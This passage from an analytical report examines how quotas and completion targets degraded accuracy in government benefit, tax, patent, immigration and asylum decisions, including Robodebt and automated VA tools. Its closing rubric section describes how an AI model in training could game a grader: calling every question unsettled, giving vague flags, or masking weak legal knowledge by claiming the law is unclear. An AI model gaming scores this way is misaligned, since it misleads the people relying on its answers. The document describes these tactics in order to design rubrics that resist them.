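An extreme case from Philadelphia shows how much a completion target can lead managers to tolerate. Before VA releases a decision, a senior employee is supposed to check the file and authorize the result. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes a senior employee who authorized about 85,300 claims in three years, roughly 19 times the national average. The employee spent an average of 4.7 minutes on each claim, compared with about 21 minutes for colleagues elsewhere. In the first half of 2024, the employee authorized about 300 decisions without opening a single document. Auditors checked a random sample of 32 decisions from those six months and found errors in 27.

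The director of the Philadelphia office had a performance standard based on completed claims, and such standards sometimes affect bonuses. One employee accounted for between 36 and 56 percent of the office's yearly goal. In October 2023, the district director warned that nobody could physically authorize so many claims and do the job properly. The office then set a limit of eight to ten authorizations an hour, which the employee sometimes exceeded. The limit did nothing to ensure that the employee read the necessary documents.

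Quality reviewers generally examined three random cases a month for each employee in this role. At that rate, they would have seen 36 of the 28,225 claims the employee authorized in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 780. The employee met the accuracy standard every year. An agency that reviewed an AI assistant with the same fixed sample would learn just as little about thousands of its answers.

The auditors did not sample the work of slower colleagues, so they could not compare this error rate with theirs. The errors they described were failures to check, not wrong answers to open legal questions. In two decisions, for instance, staff overlooked a disability the veteran had claimed, and the authorizer could have caught the omission by opening the required documents.

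The case is better evidence about managers than about individual employees. The managers knew how fast the employee worked, heard a warning, and kept defending an arrangement that helped them reach their goal. They may have done so in good faith, since they said the employee mostly handled simple claims that a supervisor had already screened.

### Canada's tax contact centres

Officials who answer the telephone have even less time to check. AFGE's Senate statement describes limits as short as eight and a half minutes per call at VA call centres. The union argued that such limits discourage employees from mentioning a benefit that the caller hasn't asked about.

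For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada measured the accuracy of such answers by making 167 test calls between February and May 2025 with general questions about tax and benefits. The auditors also assessed a representative sample of 153 recorded calls from real callers, some with general questions and others with questions about their own accounts.

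| Area | Test calls: accurate | Test calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The 17 percent accuracy on individual tax questions is alarming, but it doesn't represent the whole service. General questions make up only about 20 percent of the calls that agents answer, and agents did much better on recorded calls than on the auditors' own questions. Many of the recorded calls were about online account problems, which may be easier to handle than questions about tax rules.

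When the agency evaluated its agents, accuracy and completeness together made up only 9 percent of the score ("less than 9%" in the auditors' summary). Productivity made up 45 percent, split equally between average handling time and keeping to a schedule. The agency's figures for handling time include time on hold. After reaching an agent in the auditors' general test calls, callers spent 27 percent of the time on hold while the agent looked something up or transferred the call. Checking a doubtful answer or passing it to a colleague therefore added to handling time, which counted two and a half times as much as accuracy and completeness.

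The agency's quality checks concealed some of the problem. In a sample of 51 evaluations, its evaluators had rated all the business tax calls accurate and complete. The auditors reviewed the same calls and judged 90 percent accurate but only 50 percent complete. In one case, the evaluator had assessed only one of the agent's answers and marked the call accurate, although the others were wrong.

In 2017, this agency had already met one target, answering 80 percent of calls within two minutes, by blocking many callers before they could join the queue. It later changed the target to 65 percent within 15 minutes, but reached only 18 percent in 2024–25. That year, it also diverted about 8.6 million calls to its automated service without offering callers the option to speak to an agent.

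The blocked calls were a direct response to a target, but the link between the scoring weights and wrong answers is much less certain. The auditors did not compare agents scored under different weights. The number of agents also fell by 22 percent in a year, and poor training or poor search tools could explain many of the mistakes. Auditors could mark answers to the test questions as right or wrong, so the errors reflect difficulty or carelessness rather than unsettled law.

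The auditors also asked Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, six tax questions. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five. Its replies were brief and gave little context. With only six questions, chance could easily account for much of the gap, and the published results don't show whether any of the tools' answers expressed uncertainty. Charlie is software and doesn't work shifts, so its mistakes probably have more to do with its design and content than with pressure to end a conversation.

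The agency agreed to give accuracy more weight and promised to finish reviewing its evaluation system by September 2026. It had already cut the number of quality assessments from eight to five per agent each month, citing the cost. It also planned to let a newer generative AI chatbot answer questions on more topics from November 2025.

### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examination provides much better evidence of cause. A US patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to see whether an invention is new and not obvious. The Patent and Trademark Office sets the hours for each application according to the technology and the examiner's grade:

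expected hours = base hours / grade factor

In the years that economists have studied most closely, the factor was 0.7 for a junior examiner at grade GS-7, 1.0 at GS-12 and 1.35 at GS-14. For an application with a base of 20 hours, dividing by the factor gives the GS-7 examiner about 28.6 hours and the GS-14 examiner about 14.8, so a promotion reduces the time an examiner has for the same kind of work.

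In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used a natural experiment, following individual patent examiners through a series of promotions that reduced the time they had to review each application. As their time shrank, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

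Comparing each examiner before and after promotion rules out the possibility that senior examiners were simply more lenient people. Experience builds up gradually, while the time allowance drops in a single step at promotion, so a sudden change at that point is more likely to come from the lost time. Promotion can also bring more independence from supervisors, which is harder to rule out as a cause. The study is still far stronger evidence of causation than the audits, because it compares the same people under different time allowances.

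Examiners with less time granted more patents because patent law requires the office to give a reason for refusing one. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason will tend to grant. Other agencies have different defaults. Haste could increase denials in a benefits office where a caseworker can deny a claim with a standard notice but has to document an award in detail.

The examiners' main problem was difficulty, particularly in finding documents. The packer's claim is a close parallel, because an examiner who misses an earlier patent and a caseworker who misses Panel A's rulings both decide as though a relevant document did not exist. An AI assistant can search much faster than a person, so the effect of lost hours doesn't carry over directly. But a developer who limits searches per question to save money or shorten the wait may produce the same kind of error.

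### Quotas for immigration judges

For about three years from 1 October 2018, the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the US immigration courts for the Justice Department, required each judge to complete 700 cases a year for a satisfactory rating. Breisblatt (2018), in *Immigration Judge Quotas Could Result in Assembly Line Justice*, put this at about three cases every working day.

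Under the plan, judges were also supposed to finish 95 percent of their main hearings on the first date set, although postponements often give people time to find evidence or a lawyer. Another target was for higher bodies to send back fewer than 15 percent of a judge's appealed decisions. This target checks quality, but only in cases that somebody appeals.

EOIR reportedly ended the individual quota in October 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. In September 2025, it introduced metrics for whole courts instead. The project's *EOIR issues Policy Memorandum 25-47 specifying agency adjudication priorities* notes that EOIR is not bringing back individual measures "at this time". EOIR also told judges that prioritizing a case does not require a particular outcome.

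Judges may feel the pressure anyway, since supervising judges monitor each court's progress. Jennifer Peyton, a judge the administration had dismissed, called the new metrics unachievable, especially for understaffed courts (The Indiana Lawyer, *Immigration courts given ‘performance metrics’*). EOIR (2026) nevertheless reported a record of nearly 974,000 completed cases in fiscal year 2026. It also hired more than 300 permanent judges that year, so it is unclear how much the metrics contributed.

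The effect of the earlier quota is just as hard to isolate. It applied to every judge from the same day, so there was no comparison group. In 2018, the Attorney General also restricted postponements and narrowed the grounds for asylum, and any later change in judges' decisions could have come from these rules. No known study separates their effects from the quota's.

Immigration judges face unsettled law. For example, asylum can depend on whether someone belongs to a "particular social group", and federal appeals courts have disagreed about parts of that test. But unlike an AI assistant, a judge has the power to rule on such a question, so the risk from a quota is that she rules carelessly.

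### An accuracy rate that missed legal error

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which reviews VA's benefit decisions, had both a production quota and a measure of accuracy. Staff attorneys draft its decisions and judges sign them. In fiscal year 2018, the Board raised each attorney's quota from 125 to 169 cases a year. Its output rose by 62 percent, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a commentary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The Board had also hired more staff, so the higher quota explains at most part of the increase. The Board still reported that 94 percent of its decisions were accurate.

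The reported accuracy depended on an internal review that Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues examined in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019). For nearly 15 years, the Board sent a random 5 percent of its draft decisions to a team of attorneys. When the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

Decisions were selected for review at random, which created a natural experiment. If the review removed legal errors, veterans should have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or a higher court should have overturned fewer of them. Using records of nearly 600,000 cases, Ho and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on either outcome.

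They concluded from internal records that the programme's two aims conflicted. The reviewers were supposed to correct errors, but every error they recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board used to judge its own performance.

This is strong causal evidence that the review did not reduce appeals or reversals. It does not estimate the quota's effect, because the Board selected drafts for review at random but did not assign quotas that way. The study is also the closest to unsettled law, since the Board's cases include disputes over what a statute or regulation means. However, Ho and colleagues did not analyse those disputes separately.

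The Board still decides what counts as an error. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), testimony from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes monthly checks of a random sample of drafts for certain types of "Board-defined errors". GAO also found that the Board had not fully assessed why common errors occurred. If the definition covers only clear mistakes, a draft that takes one side of an open question without mentioning the other will count as accurate. An AI assistant's accuracy score has the same weakness when the answer key treats open questions as settled.

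Board attorneys now have higher quotas than a few years ago. AFGE's 2026 briefing reports that they must complete 156, 169 or 182 cases a year, depending on their grade. They used to be able to meet a quota for issues decided instead, but the Board has abolished that option. Attorneys now get the same credit for a case with one simple issue as for a case with a dozen difficult ones.

These quotas are in legal dispute. In March 2026, a federal judge issued an injunction in the unions' case against the government, and VA has appealed. AFGE Local 17's *Links and Documents for Board Attorneys* claims that the Board has refused to restore an earlier agreement on attorney standards despite the court's order. In a survey that the union commissioned, about 97 percent of Board attorneys said that the new quotas had made factual or legal errors more likely. The respondents had a stake in the result,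 and the survey recorded their opinions rather than counting errors.

The quotas may also encourage attorneys to send cases back. One attorney told NOTUS that colleagues now return a case to the regional office as soon as they find one mistake, without reviewing the rest of the file, because they have a production goal to meet. This is a single anonymous account, but it fits the way the two offices appear to count their work. A claims processor who defers a claim leaves it open and may lose credit, whereas a Board attorney who sends a case back has finished with it. If a benefits office counted every referral to counsel as a closed case, its AI assistant would probably refer far too many.

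## Automated government systems in use: what agencies count and what went wrong

A quota can cost an attorney her job, but an AI assistant has no job to lose. For an agency's measure to change an assistant's answers, someone has to build it into the system. There are at least five ways to do that:

1. Managers can choose the vendor or version that refers the fewest questions.
2. They can change a confidence setting, the score below which a system declines to answer or passes a case to a person.
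3. They can write the measure into the system instructions, the standing text that a language model reads before each question.
4. A developer can fine-tune the model on closed case files, which reflect the targets officials worked under.
5. A developer can use feedback logs, meaning records of past conversations and ratings, to decide what to improve.

The most direct evidence comes from Blank and Osofsky, who report that Federal Student Aid, the US office for student loans and grants, logs conversations with its virtual assistant, Aidan, and uses the logs to improve quality and develop new skills. They don't describe how the office decides which conversations went well. If it counted every conversation that ended without a handover as a success, changes based on the logs would favour answers over referrals.

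Officials told Blank and Osofsky that they saw a drop in "I don't know" replies as an important sign of a tool's success. Such a target could affect confidence settings. US Citizenship and Immigration Services reported that by 2020 its chatbot, Emma, had greatly reduced these replies and had a "success rate" of 93 percent in English and 90 percent in Spanish. Officials described reducing the replies by adding information, which is a good remedy when the law is settled, and none described lowering a confidence threshold.

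There is little evidence for the other routes. Agencies often buy the basic technology from outside companies, but no known document shows an agency choosing a product for its low referral rate. No known public record shows that the government tools below had a throughput target in their system instructions or were fine-tuned on closed case files. The bank's customer support agent shows that developers can train a model with an automation goal in mind, but that was a private project.

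| System | How it works | Measure the agency has emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Tax Assistant (US) | Rule-based: fixed questions lead to prewritten answers | Number of requests answered |
| Emma (US) | Language software matches questions to prewritten answers | "Success rate" |
| Social Security phone bot (US) | Unclear, but callers report canned answers | Share of calls handled |
| Automated Decision Support (US) | Apparently keyword searches and rules | Processing speed |
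| Survivor benefits automation (US) | Rule-based | Number of pending claims |
| Asylum tools (UK) | Language models | Minutes saved per case |
| Robodebt (Australia) | Rule-based: a fixed calculation | Savings |

A rule-based system gives the results its designers specified, so its mistakes can show how an institution's priorities influenced the designers. They are not evidence of behaviour that a model learned from ratings. In the table, only the asylum tools clearly use language models to write new text.

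### A tax answer that leaves out the dispute

Blank and Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for presenting complex law as though it were simple without changing the law itself. One of their examples is a car salesman who hopes to become a manager at his dealership and wants to deduct the cost of an MBA. He consults the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant:

1. He selects the topic of work-related education expenses.
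2. The tool asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade or his employer's. He answers no, because the dealership doesn't formally require its managers to have one.
3. He answers a few more questions.
4. The tool tells him that the expenses are deductible.

The IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results. Blank and Osofsky cite two decisions that allowed them, from 1977 and 2005, and two that did not, from 1983 and 1988. The tool's answer doesn't mention the dispute, and the tool includes no question about why he wants the degree. The answer doesn't bind the IRS in an audit, and he can't use it to show that he had a reasonable basis for the deduction if the IRS seeks a negligence penalty. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, likewise notes that people whom informal guidance misleads have little legal recourse.

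Courts probably decided some of those cases differently because the facts differed, so the example combines unsettled law with missing facts. A good reply would ask about the facts that matter to the courts and warn the salesman that the IRS might contest the deduction.

The tool can also mislead people when the IRS has already published a ruling. When the parents of a college swimmer use it to find out whether her scholarship is taxable, its only question is how much of the money is payment for required services. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, the answer depends on whether the university would cancel the scholarship if she couldn't compete. Adding a question about this would let the tool handle the case without a referral.

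The agencies' evaluations of their tools would not have caught the MBA problem. Blank and Osofsky conducted ten interviews, some at the agencies with the most developed tools. One agency maintained that its tool could not give a wrong answer, because staff had approved every answer in advance. Its internal checks tested only whether the tool had matched the right answer to the question. The flat yes on the MBA would pass that check, while "I don't know" would count as a failure. A grounded flag could also pass, but only if staff had written it into the approved answers.

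Officials said staff also shortened answers because users complained about long ones and tests showed that people didn't read them. This is the closest evidence from government of feedback discouraging a full explanation, although human writers were the ones responding to the feedback. When the interviews took place in 2021, none of the agencies let their tools compose their own guidance.

The alternative to a simplified answer was often no answer, since IRS representatives answered only 11 percent of calls in 2021. The agency also tried to limit the tool to topics that didn't need lengthy legal analysis, which is sensible if the people choosing the topics know which legal questions are unsettled. Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies tell users when the law is unsettled.

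### Calls handled by Social Security's bot

The Social Security Administration uses its new phone bot to answer calls about benefits. The agency announced in July 2025 that the bot was handling nearly 41 percent of calls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security praises its new chatbot*.

That figure doesn't show how many callers got the help they needed. John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called to ask how his son could avoid overpayments that the government might later reclaim. The bot repeated general answers until it malfunctioned and he reached a person. It's unclear whether the agency would count his call as handled. Nothing suggests that the law on his question was unsettled, but a bot that can't recognise an unusual question is also unlikely to recognise when the law is unsettled.

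Commissioner Frank Bisignano told House lawmakers that he had overseen a redesign of the agency's public performance page to emphasise automated calls and make waiting times less prominent. He called the waiting times "discouraging" and suggested that publishing them might put people off calling. The agency has since updated the page, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said Bisignano had agreed to allow an audit of its customer service data.

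The bot is also the closest thing to a documented case of an agency choosing between versions of a system. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, said that her team had developed a similar bot but held it back to tidy the rules and policies it drew on, so that its answers would be accurate and consistent. In her view, the new leadership released the bot first and planned to fix it later. Her account and those of other former officials are one-sided, since the agency did not answer reporters' questions. They also don't show that a target for automated calls caused the early release.

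### Deciding when a veteran's claim is ready

Automated Decision Support, which VA introduced in December 2021, has more influence over individual cases than a phone bot. KSL published an investigation of it by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. For certain medical conditions, the tool works as follows:

1. It collects the veteran's medical records from VA and from military service.
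2. It scans them for keywords and data points and writes a summary.
3. It judges whether the file contains enough evidence for a decision.
4. If it finds too little, it orders a medical examination. Otherwise, it sends the claim to a human rater, who uses the summary as a reference.

Step 3 tests for a missing-fact gap. If the tool passes a claim that still needs an examination and the rater doesn't notice, VA has failed in its legal duty to help the veteran gather evidence. In a 2025 case, the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's service treatment records. VA had denied an asthma claim without an examination, and the Board sent the claim back.

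A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask for a higher-level review by a more senior employee. Reviewers sent back about 23 percent of decisions for more evidence and reconsideration in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool's launch, and 35 percent in fiscal year 2026. Recorded errors in evidence collection rose from about 66,000 to more than 329,000.

VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the increase to the number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. That could explain most of the roughly fivefold rise in recorded errors, but more reviews don't by themselves explain why a larger share of decisions was returned. Slaven did not address that point when The Beam raised it.

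The rise in the share is still weak evidence against the tool. VA's statistics don't separate human errors from automated ones, and the mix of claims changed after the 2022 law that made more veterans eligible. Pressure on staff may also have increased, and veterans may have become better at choosing which decisions to challenge. An earlier Inspector General report, covered by Fox News, found wrong decisions in 27 percent of 60 automated claims for high blood pressure. That is more direct evidence of a problem, but there was no matching sample of manual claims, so it can't show that automation made decisions worse.

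Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, testified in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94 percent, its highest in two years. That figure scores each medical condition separately, whereas the roughly 83 percent in VA's public data is the share of whole claims without errors. The two figures are compatible. If each condition has a 94 percent chance of being right and errors are independent, a claim with three conditions has a 0.94³, or 83 percent, chance of containing no error.

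Neither the return rate nor the error count captures every mistake. VA records these errors only when a veteran challenges a decision, so it misses those in decisions nobody challenges. An unnecessary examination delays a claim but is unlikely to be counted as a failure to gather evidence. The tool was processing about 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, and VA plans to use it on 90 percent of all claims by the end of 2027.

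### Survivor benefits without a human decision

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a system that decides some claims from the families of dead veterans. The system reads death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules. If a claim meets every rule, the system can grant it, authorise payment and write to the family without human involvement. It never denies a claim, and sends any it can't grant to staff.

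This cautious division of authority works only if the rules identify which claims need a person. *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a case in which they didn't. The case required a medical opinion to establish a link between hypertension and pulmonary hypertension, which are different conditions, but the system approved payments totalling $22,692 within two days.

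The auditors examined 160 decisions from the year to August 2024, half of them involving high blood pressure. They estimated that at least 2 percent of about 8,100 automated grants had errors affecting payment, costing at least $2.7 million, and that at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. But the evidence supported most of the grants, and some defects were minor, such as information in the wrong order.

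At least 7,000 notices omitted findings in the survivor's favour, such as that the death resulted from military service. These findings generally bind VA in later decisions, so a survivor needs to know about them if a dispute arises.

VA's own checks missed much of this. Its checklist for automated claims covered whether the system had read the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. Unlike the checklist for manual claims, it did not cover whether the letter met the legal requirements. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and the fault was still common years later.

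When the auditors presented their findings in March 2025, VA stopped requiring a full written explanation for survivor claims, both manual and automated. This was one of the requirements the system had been failing to meet. The auditors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but noted that the system cannot identify cases that need a longer one. A case with an open legal question would probably need one.

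The measures VA reports to Congress would not reveal these defects. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports Devlin's testimony that the number of pending claims for this benefit fell from 29,299 in January 2025 to 9,349 in March 2026. A grant with a defective letter reduces that number as much as one with a correct letter. But the defects began well before this reduction, so the recent drive to clear claims can't have been their original cause.

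Congress may not have known that any VA decisions were fully automated. A 2022 law required VA to explain how its modernisation plan would avoid end-to-end automation, but the plan did not disclose that some survivor claims were already fully automated. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a VA official told a House hearing on the backlog that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That may be literally true, because survivor benefits are a separate programme.

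The VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation on the checklist in July 2026 after VA acted on it, but lists its recommendation to fix the automation as open.

### Minutes saved on asylum claims

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has two tools that generate text for officials. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other finds and summarises official notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. Neither tool decides claims. *Automating the hostile environment*, from the British campaign group Open Rights Group, links both to ChatGPT-4.

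The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots that ran between May and December 2024. It compared officials who used each tool with others who didn't, and examined time, decision quality, unintended effects, users' opinions and cost. Officials with the summary tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32 percent) faster on average. Those with the search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The officials logged this data themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices based on availability.

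Reviewers also put some decisions from each group through the department's usual quality check. Similar proportions passed, so the Home Office concluded that the tools had not affected quality. The published evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions checked or the pass rates, so readers can't tell how small a difference the check could have detected.

The summary tool's result also depends on technical specialists, who read every summary before officials could use it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested summaries that had passed a human check, and 23 percent of users were still not fully confident in the information.

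The evaluation did not measure escalation. Users reported that the answer was sufficient for 82 percent of their queries, but an official could report this without knowing that the search tool had left out a conflicting source. For example, two official notes might give conflicting accounts of whether a religious minority could live safely in part of a country, and the tool might summarise only one of them. A useful test would include questions on which the sources conflict and record whether the tool mentions the conflict and whether the official then seeks advice.

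Ministers have since cited the time savings, including Norris (2026) in *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question about the merits of using AI on asylum applications. The summary tool went into operational use in April 2026. Norris said that officials must still read all the evidence and that regular quality checks continue, but he did not say whether specialists still read every summary first.

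The Home Office also has an inbox where officials can report errors in the search tool, and it was setting out a similar arrangement for summaries. Such feedback can include only the errors that officials notice. EIN reports a legal opinion stressing that both tools create new text rather than just indexing the sources, and that makes an omission easy to miss. Open Rights Group (2026) has called for published findings with independent review.

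### Robodebt and the advice that went nowhere

Australia's government went ahead with its Robodebt scheme even though government lawyers had identified a legal problem. The scheme began in 2015 and aimed to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the year, even though entitlement depended on income in each fortnight.

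For example, someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and properly claim benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so it looks as though the government overpaid her.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that reported in July 2023, found that averaging as the scheme used it was neither accurate nor lawful. Lawyers inside the government had spotted the problem before the scheme started. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, the Department of Human Services set out the idea in a June 2014 memo that didn't identify legislation as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services separately sought legal advice and learned in November that averaging did not accord with the legislation. The inquiry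 found no evidence that Human Services received that advice.

Human Services could have asked for its own legal advice. SBS reports that the department consulted lawyers three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. Social Services could have sought a further opinion from the Australian Government Solicitor in 2014. No one who was both able and willing to stop the proposal therefore learned of the legal doubt.

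The scheme went to Cabinet as a 2015–16 budget measure intended to save money. A warning that it needed new legislation would presumably have delayed or endangered the savings. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarks on how little interest there seems to have been in the scheme's legality and how far public servants went to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". Her finding can't show how officials would have behaved without a savings target, but it rests on documents and testimony, so it is much more direct evidence of motive than a rise in an error rate.

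Investigators have disagreed about whether the minister responsible, Scott Morrison, should have asked more questions. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a strongly partisan outlet, quotes a chapter of the inquiry's report that was sealed until 2026. In it, Holmes criticised Morrison for not making "obvious" inquiries about why the scheme needed no change in the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which investigated specific events in the scheme's history, concluded that he was entitled to rely on his officials' advice. If that is right, leaving a legal doubt out of a briefing can prevent a minister from considering it. An AI assistant that leaves out the conflict between the panels can likewise prevent the packer's caseworker from considering that conflict.

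By 2017, the scheme was under heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, was examining it. Lawyers Weekly reports that Social Services' legal team sought advice that year to justify averaging. The new advice treated averaging as a last resort. It cited no legislation or case law and contradicted the 2014 advice. The government relied on it in its dealings with the Ombudsman, whose April 2017 report did not discuss whether averaging was lawful.

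Robodebt is an imperfect example of unsettled law. No court had ruled on averaging, but the 2014 advice was firm, and the contrary 2017 advice cited no authority. Tribunal members also began setting aside individual debts in 2017 because averaging alone did not prove them. The government did not appeal those rulings, so the question never reached a body whose decision would have bound the whole scheme.

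Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debt notices, brought a Federal Court case that finally forced an answer to the legal question. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. Later that month, with the government's consent, the court declared the demand against Amato invalid. Social Services' own lawyers had given it essentially the same answer five years earlier.

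## Scoring rubrics that reward a grounded flag and not a needless referral

A developer can make an AI assistant more likely to escalate legal doubts like those about Robodebt by giving it points for doing so. But if every referral earned points, "Please consult the legal department" would score as well as a careful account of the two panels' rulings. The developer therefore has to describe a good flag precisely enough for a grader to check each part, and has to assume that a model in training will drift toward the easiest way to earn points.

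### Six criteria for a good flag

First, the question must actually be open. A grader can't judge this from the reply alone, so lawyers have to label each test question beforehand and write down the exact point in dispute. For the packer, the point is whether a reason for quitting is "connected with the work" when a change by the employer caused it. The grader then checks whether the reply names that point. A model could fake this by calling every question unsettled, or by naming something so broad that it is always partly true, such as "the meaning of good cause is unclear". If the test includes settled questions, a model that calls everything unsettled will lose points on them. Requiring the reply to name a point that a ruling could answer yes or no prevents overly broad flags from earning credit.

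The reply must also cite authorities that exist and conflict. Software can look up each citation and confirm that any quoted passage appears in the source. Nearly half of the veterans' deferrals that auditors sampled would have failed this check because they lacked a required reference. Someone then has to check that an official could not follow both rulings on the same facts. Nagl (2026) warns in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, that quoting a passage does not show that it meets the criterion. The lookup should catch an invented ruling, but only a careful reader would notice that two real rulings came out differently just because their facts differed.

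The grader works out the result under each reading to check that the outcome depends on the open question. The packer qualifies under Panel A's reading but not under Panel B's. If her wage record showed that she had earned too little, she would not qualify under either, and the conflict would be no reason to send her claim to counsel. A model can write "the outcome depends on this question" without checking, so the rubric should require the reply to state both results. Some test cases should also contain a real conflict that doesn't change the outcome.

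To score whether a model names the right decision-maker, the agency can list who may settle which questions and how widely each ruling applies. For the packer's claim, the list would contain the department's counsel and the full board. A model could earn this point by memorising one office or by naming everybody. The rubric should therefore deduct as much for a wrong name as for a missing one, and the test should include questions that different bodies have the authority to settle.

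An assistant that flags an open question should still do the work that doesn't depend on the answer. Lawyers can list those steps, such as checking the packer's wage record, and the grader ticks off the ones that the reply completes or assigns. Only listed steps should count, so that padding a reply with trivial tasks doesn't raise its score. Some steps matter on only one reading of the law, and a reply shouldn't lose credit for leaving them out. Calculating the packer's weekly benefit, for example, is pointless if Panel B is right. Nagl describes the same problem in law exams, where a student's defensible answer to one question may mean that the next never arises. Unless the rubric records why a step is missing, it penalises that student for a sound answer.

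The last criterion is that the reply gives a view and marks it as provisional. The grader checks that the reply favours one reading, whichever it is, and gives a reason from the sources. Similarly, under German examination law, examiners may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong, although a weakly argued one can earn fewer points. A model could fake a view by writing that both readings have merit without favouring either, or by adding "provisionally" to a flat denial, though a flat denial would still fail the other criteria.

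The first four criteria work best as conditions that a flag must meet to count as grounded. If the grader only added up points, a flag that invented Panel A's ruling could still pass five of the six criteria. Nagl describes similar leniency in a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. An AI judge that had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the human committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether strict conditions would have prevented this, but they are the obvious remedy. The last two criteria make a flag more useful, so a developer could deduct 0.1 points for each one that a grounded flag misses.

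### A scoring scheme

A score for flags also needs a score for everything else the assistant might do. The values below are illustrative.

| Reply | Settled question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with no flag | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | −1 |
| Detailed flag | 0 | +1 |
| Reflexive punt | −0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant gets 90 percent of settled questions right. Answering them earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. If the assistant thinks that a question has a chance u of being open, its choice works out as follows:

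1. Answering earns 0.8 × (1 − u) − u, or 0.8 − 1.8u.
2. Flagging earns nothing if the question is settled and 1 if it is open, so it earns u on average.
3. Flagging is better when u > 0.8 − 1.8u, which means when u is above 0.8/2.8, or about 29 percent.

A detailed flag scores higher than a bare referral at every value of u. A model that can't write a proper flag still has some reason to refer a question, because a bare referral scores higher than an answer once u exceeds about 57 percent. This rubric improves on a flat reward for abstaining, which gives every referral the same score.

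The threshold depends heavily on the weights.

| Change to the scheme | Flagging pays when the chance of an open question exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| A needless flag costs 0.5 | 39% |
| A needless flag earns 0.5 | 13% |
| An unmarked answer to an open question costs 3 | 17% |
| An unmarked answer to an open question costs nothing | 44% |
| The assistant gets only 70% of settled questions right | 17% |

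The last row shows a weakness in the rubric. An assistant with poor knowledge of the law gains more from flagging, so it can mask that gap by claiming that the law is unclear. At 50 percent accuracy, flagging a settled question earns as much as answering it. Such an assistant needs a better search. Deducting 0.5 for a needless flag would raise the flagging threshold for an assistant with 70 percent accuracy to about 31 percent, close to the threshold for a good assistant.

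The mix of questions matters just as much. The table shows the average score per question for four behaviors, again with 90 percent accuracy on settled questions.

| Share of open questions | Always answer | Always flag | Always punt | Flag only open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.05 | −0.48 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.84 |
| 50% | −0.10 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.90 |

When 20 percent of questions are open, an assistant that perfectly distinguishes open questions from settled ones scores 0.40 points more per question than one that always answers. When 5 percent are open, the gain is only 0.10, and a realistic assistant would gain much less. For example, an assistant that flags 80 percent of open questions and mistakenly flags 10 percent of settled ones would average about 0.70 on the 20 percent mix, far better than always answering. On the 5 percent mix, it would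 average 0.714, compared with 0.71 for always answering.

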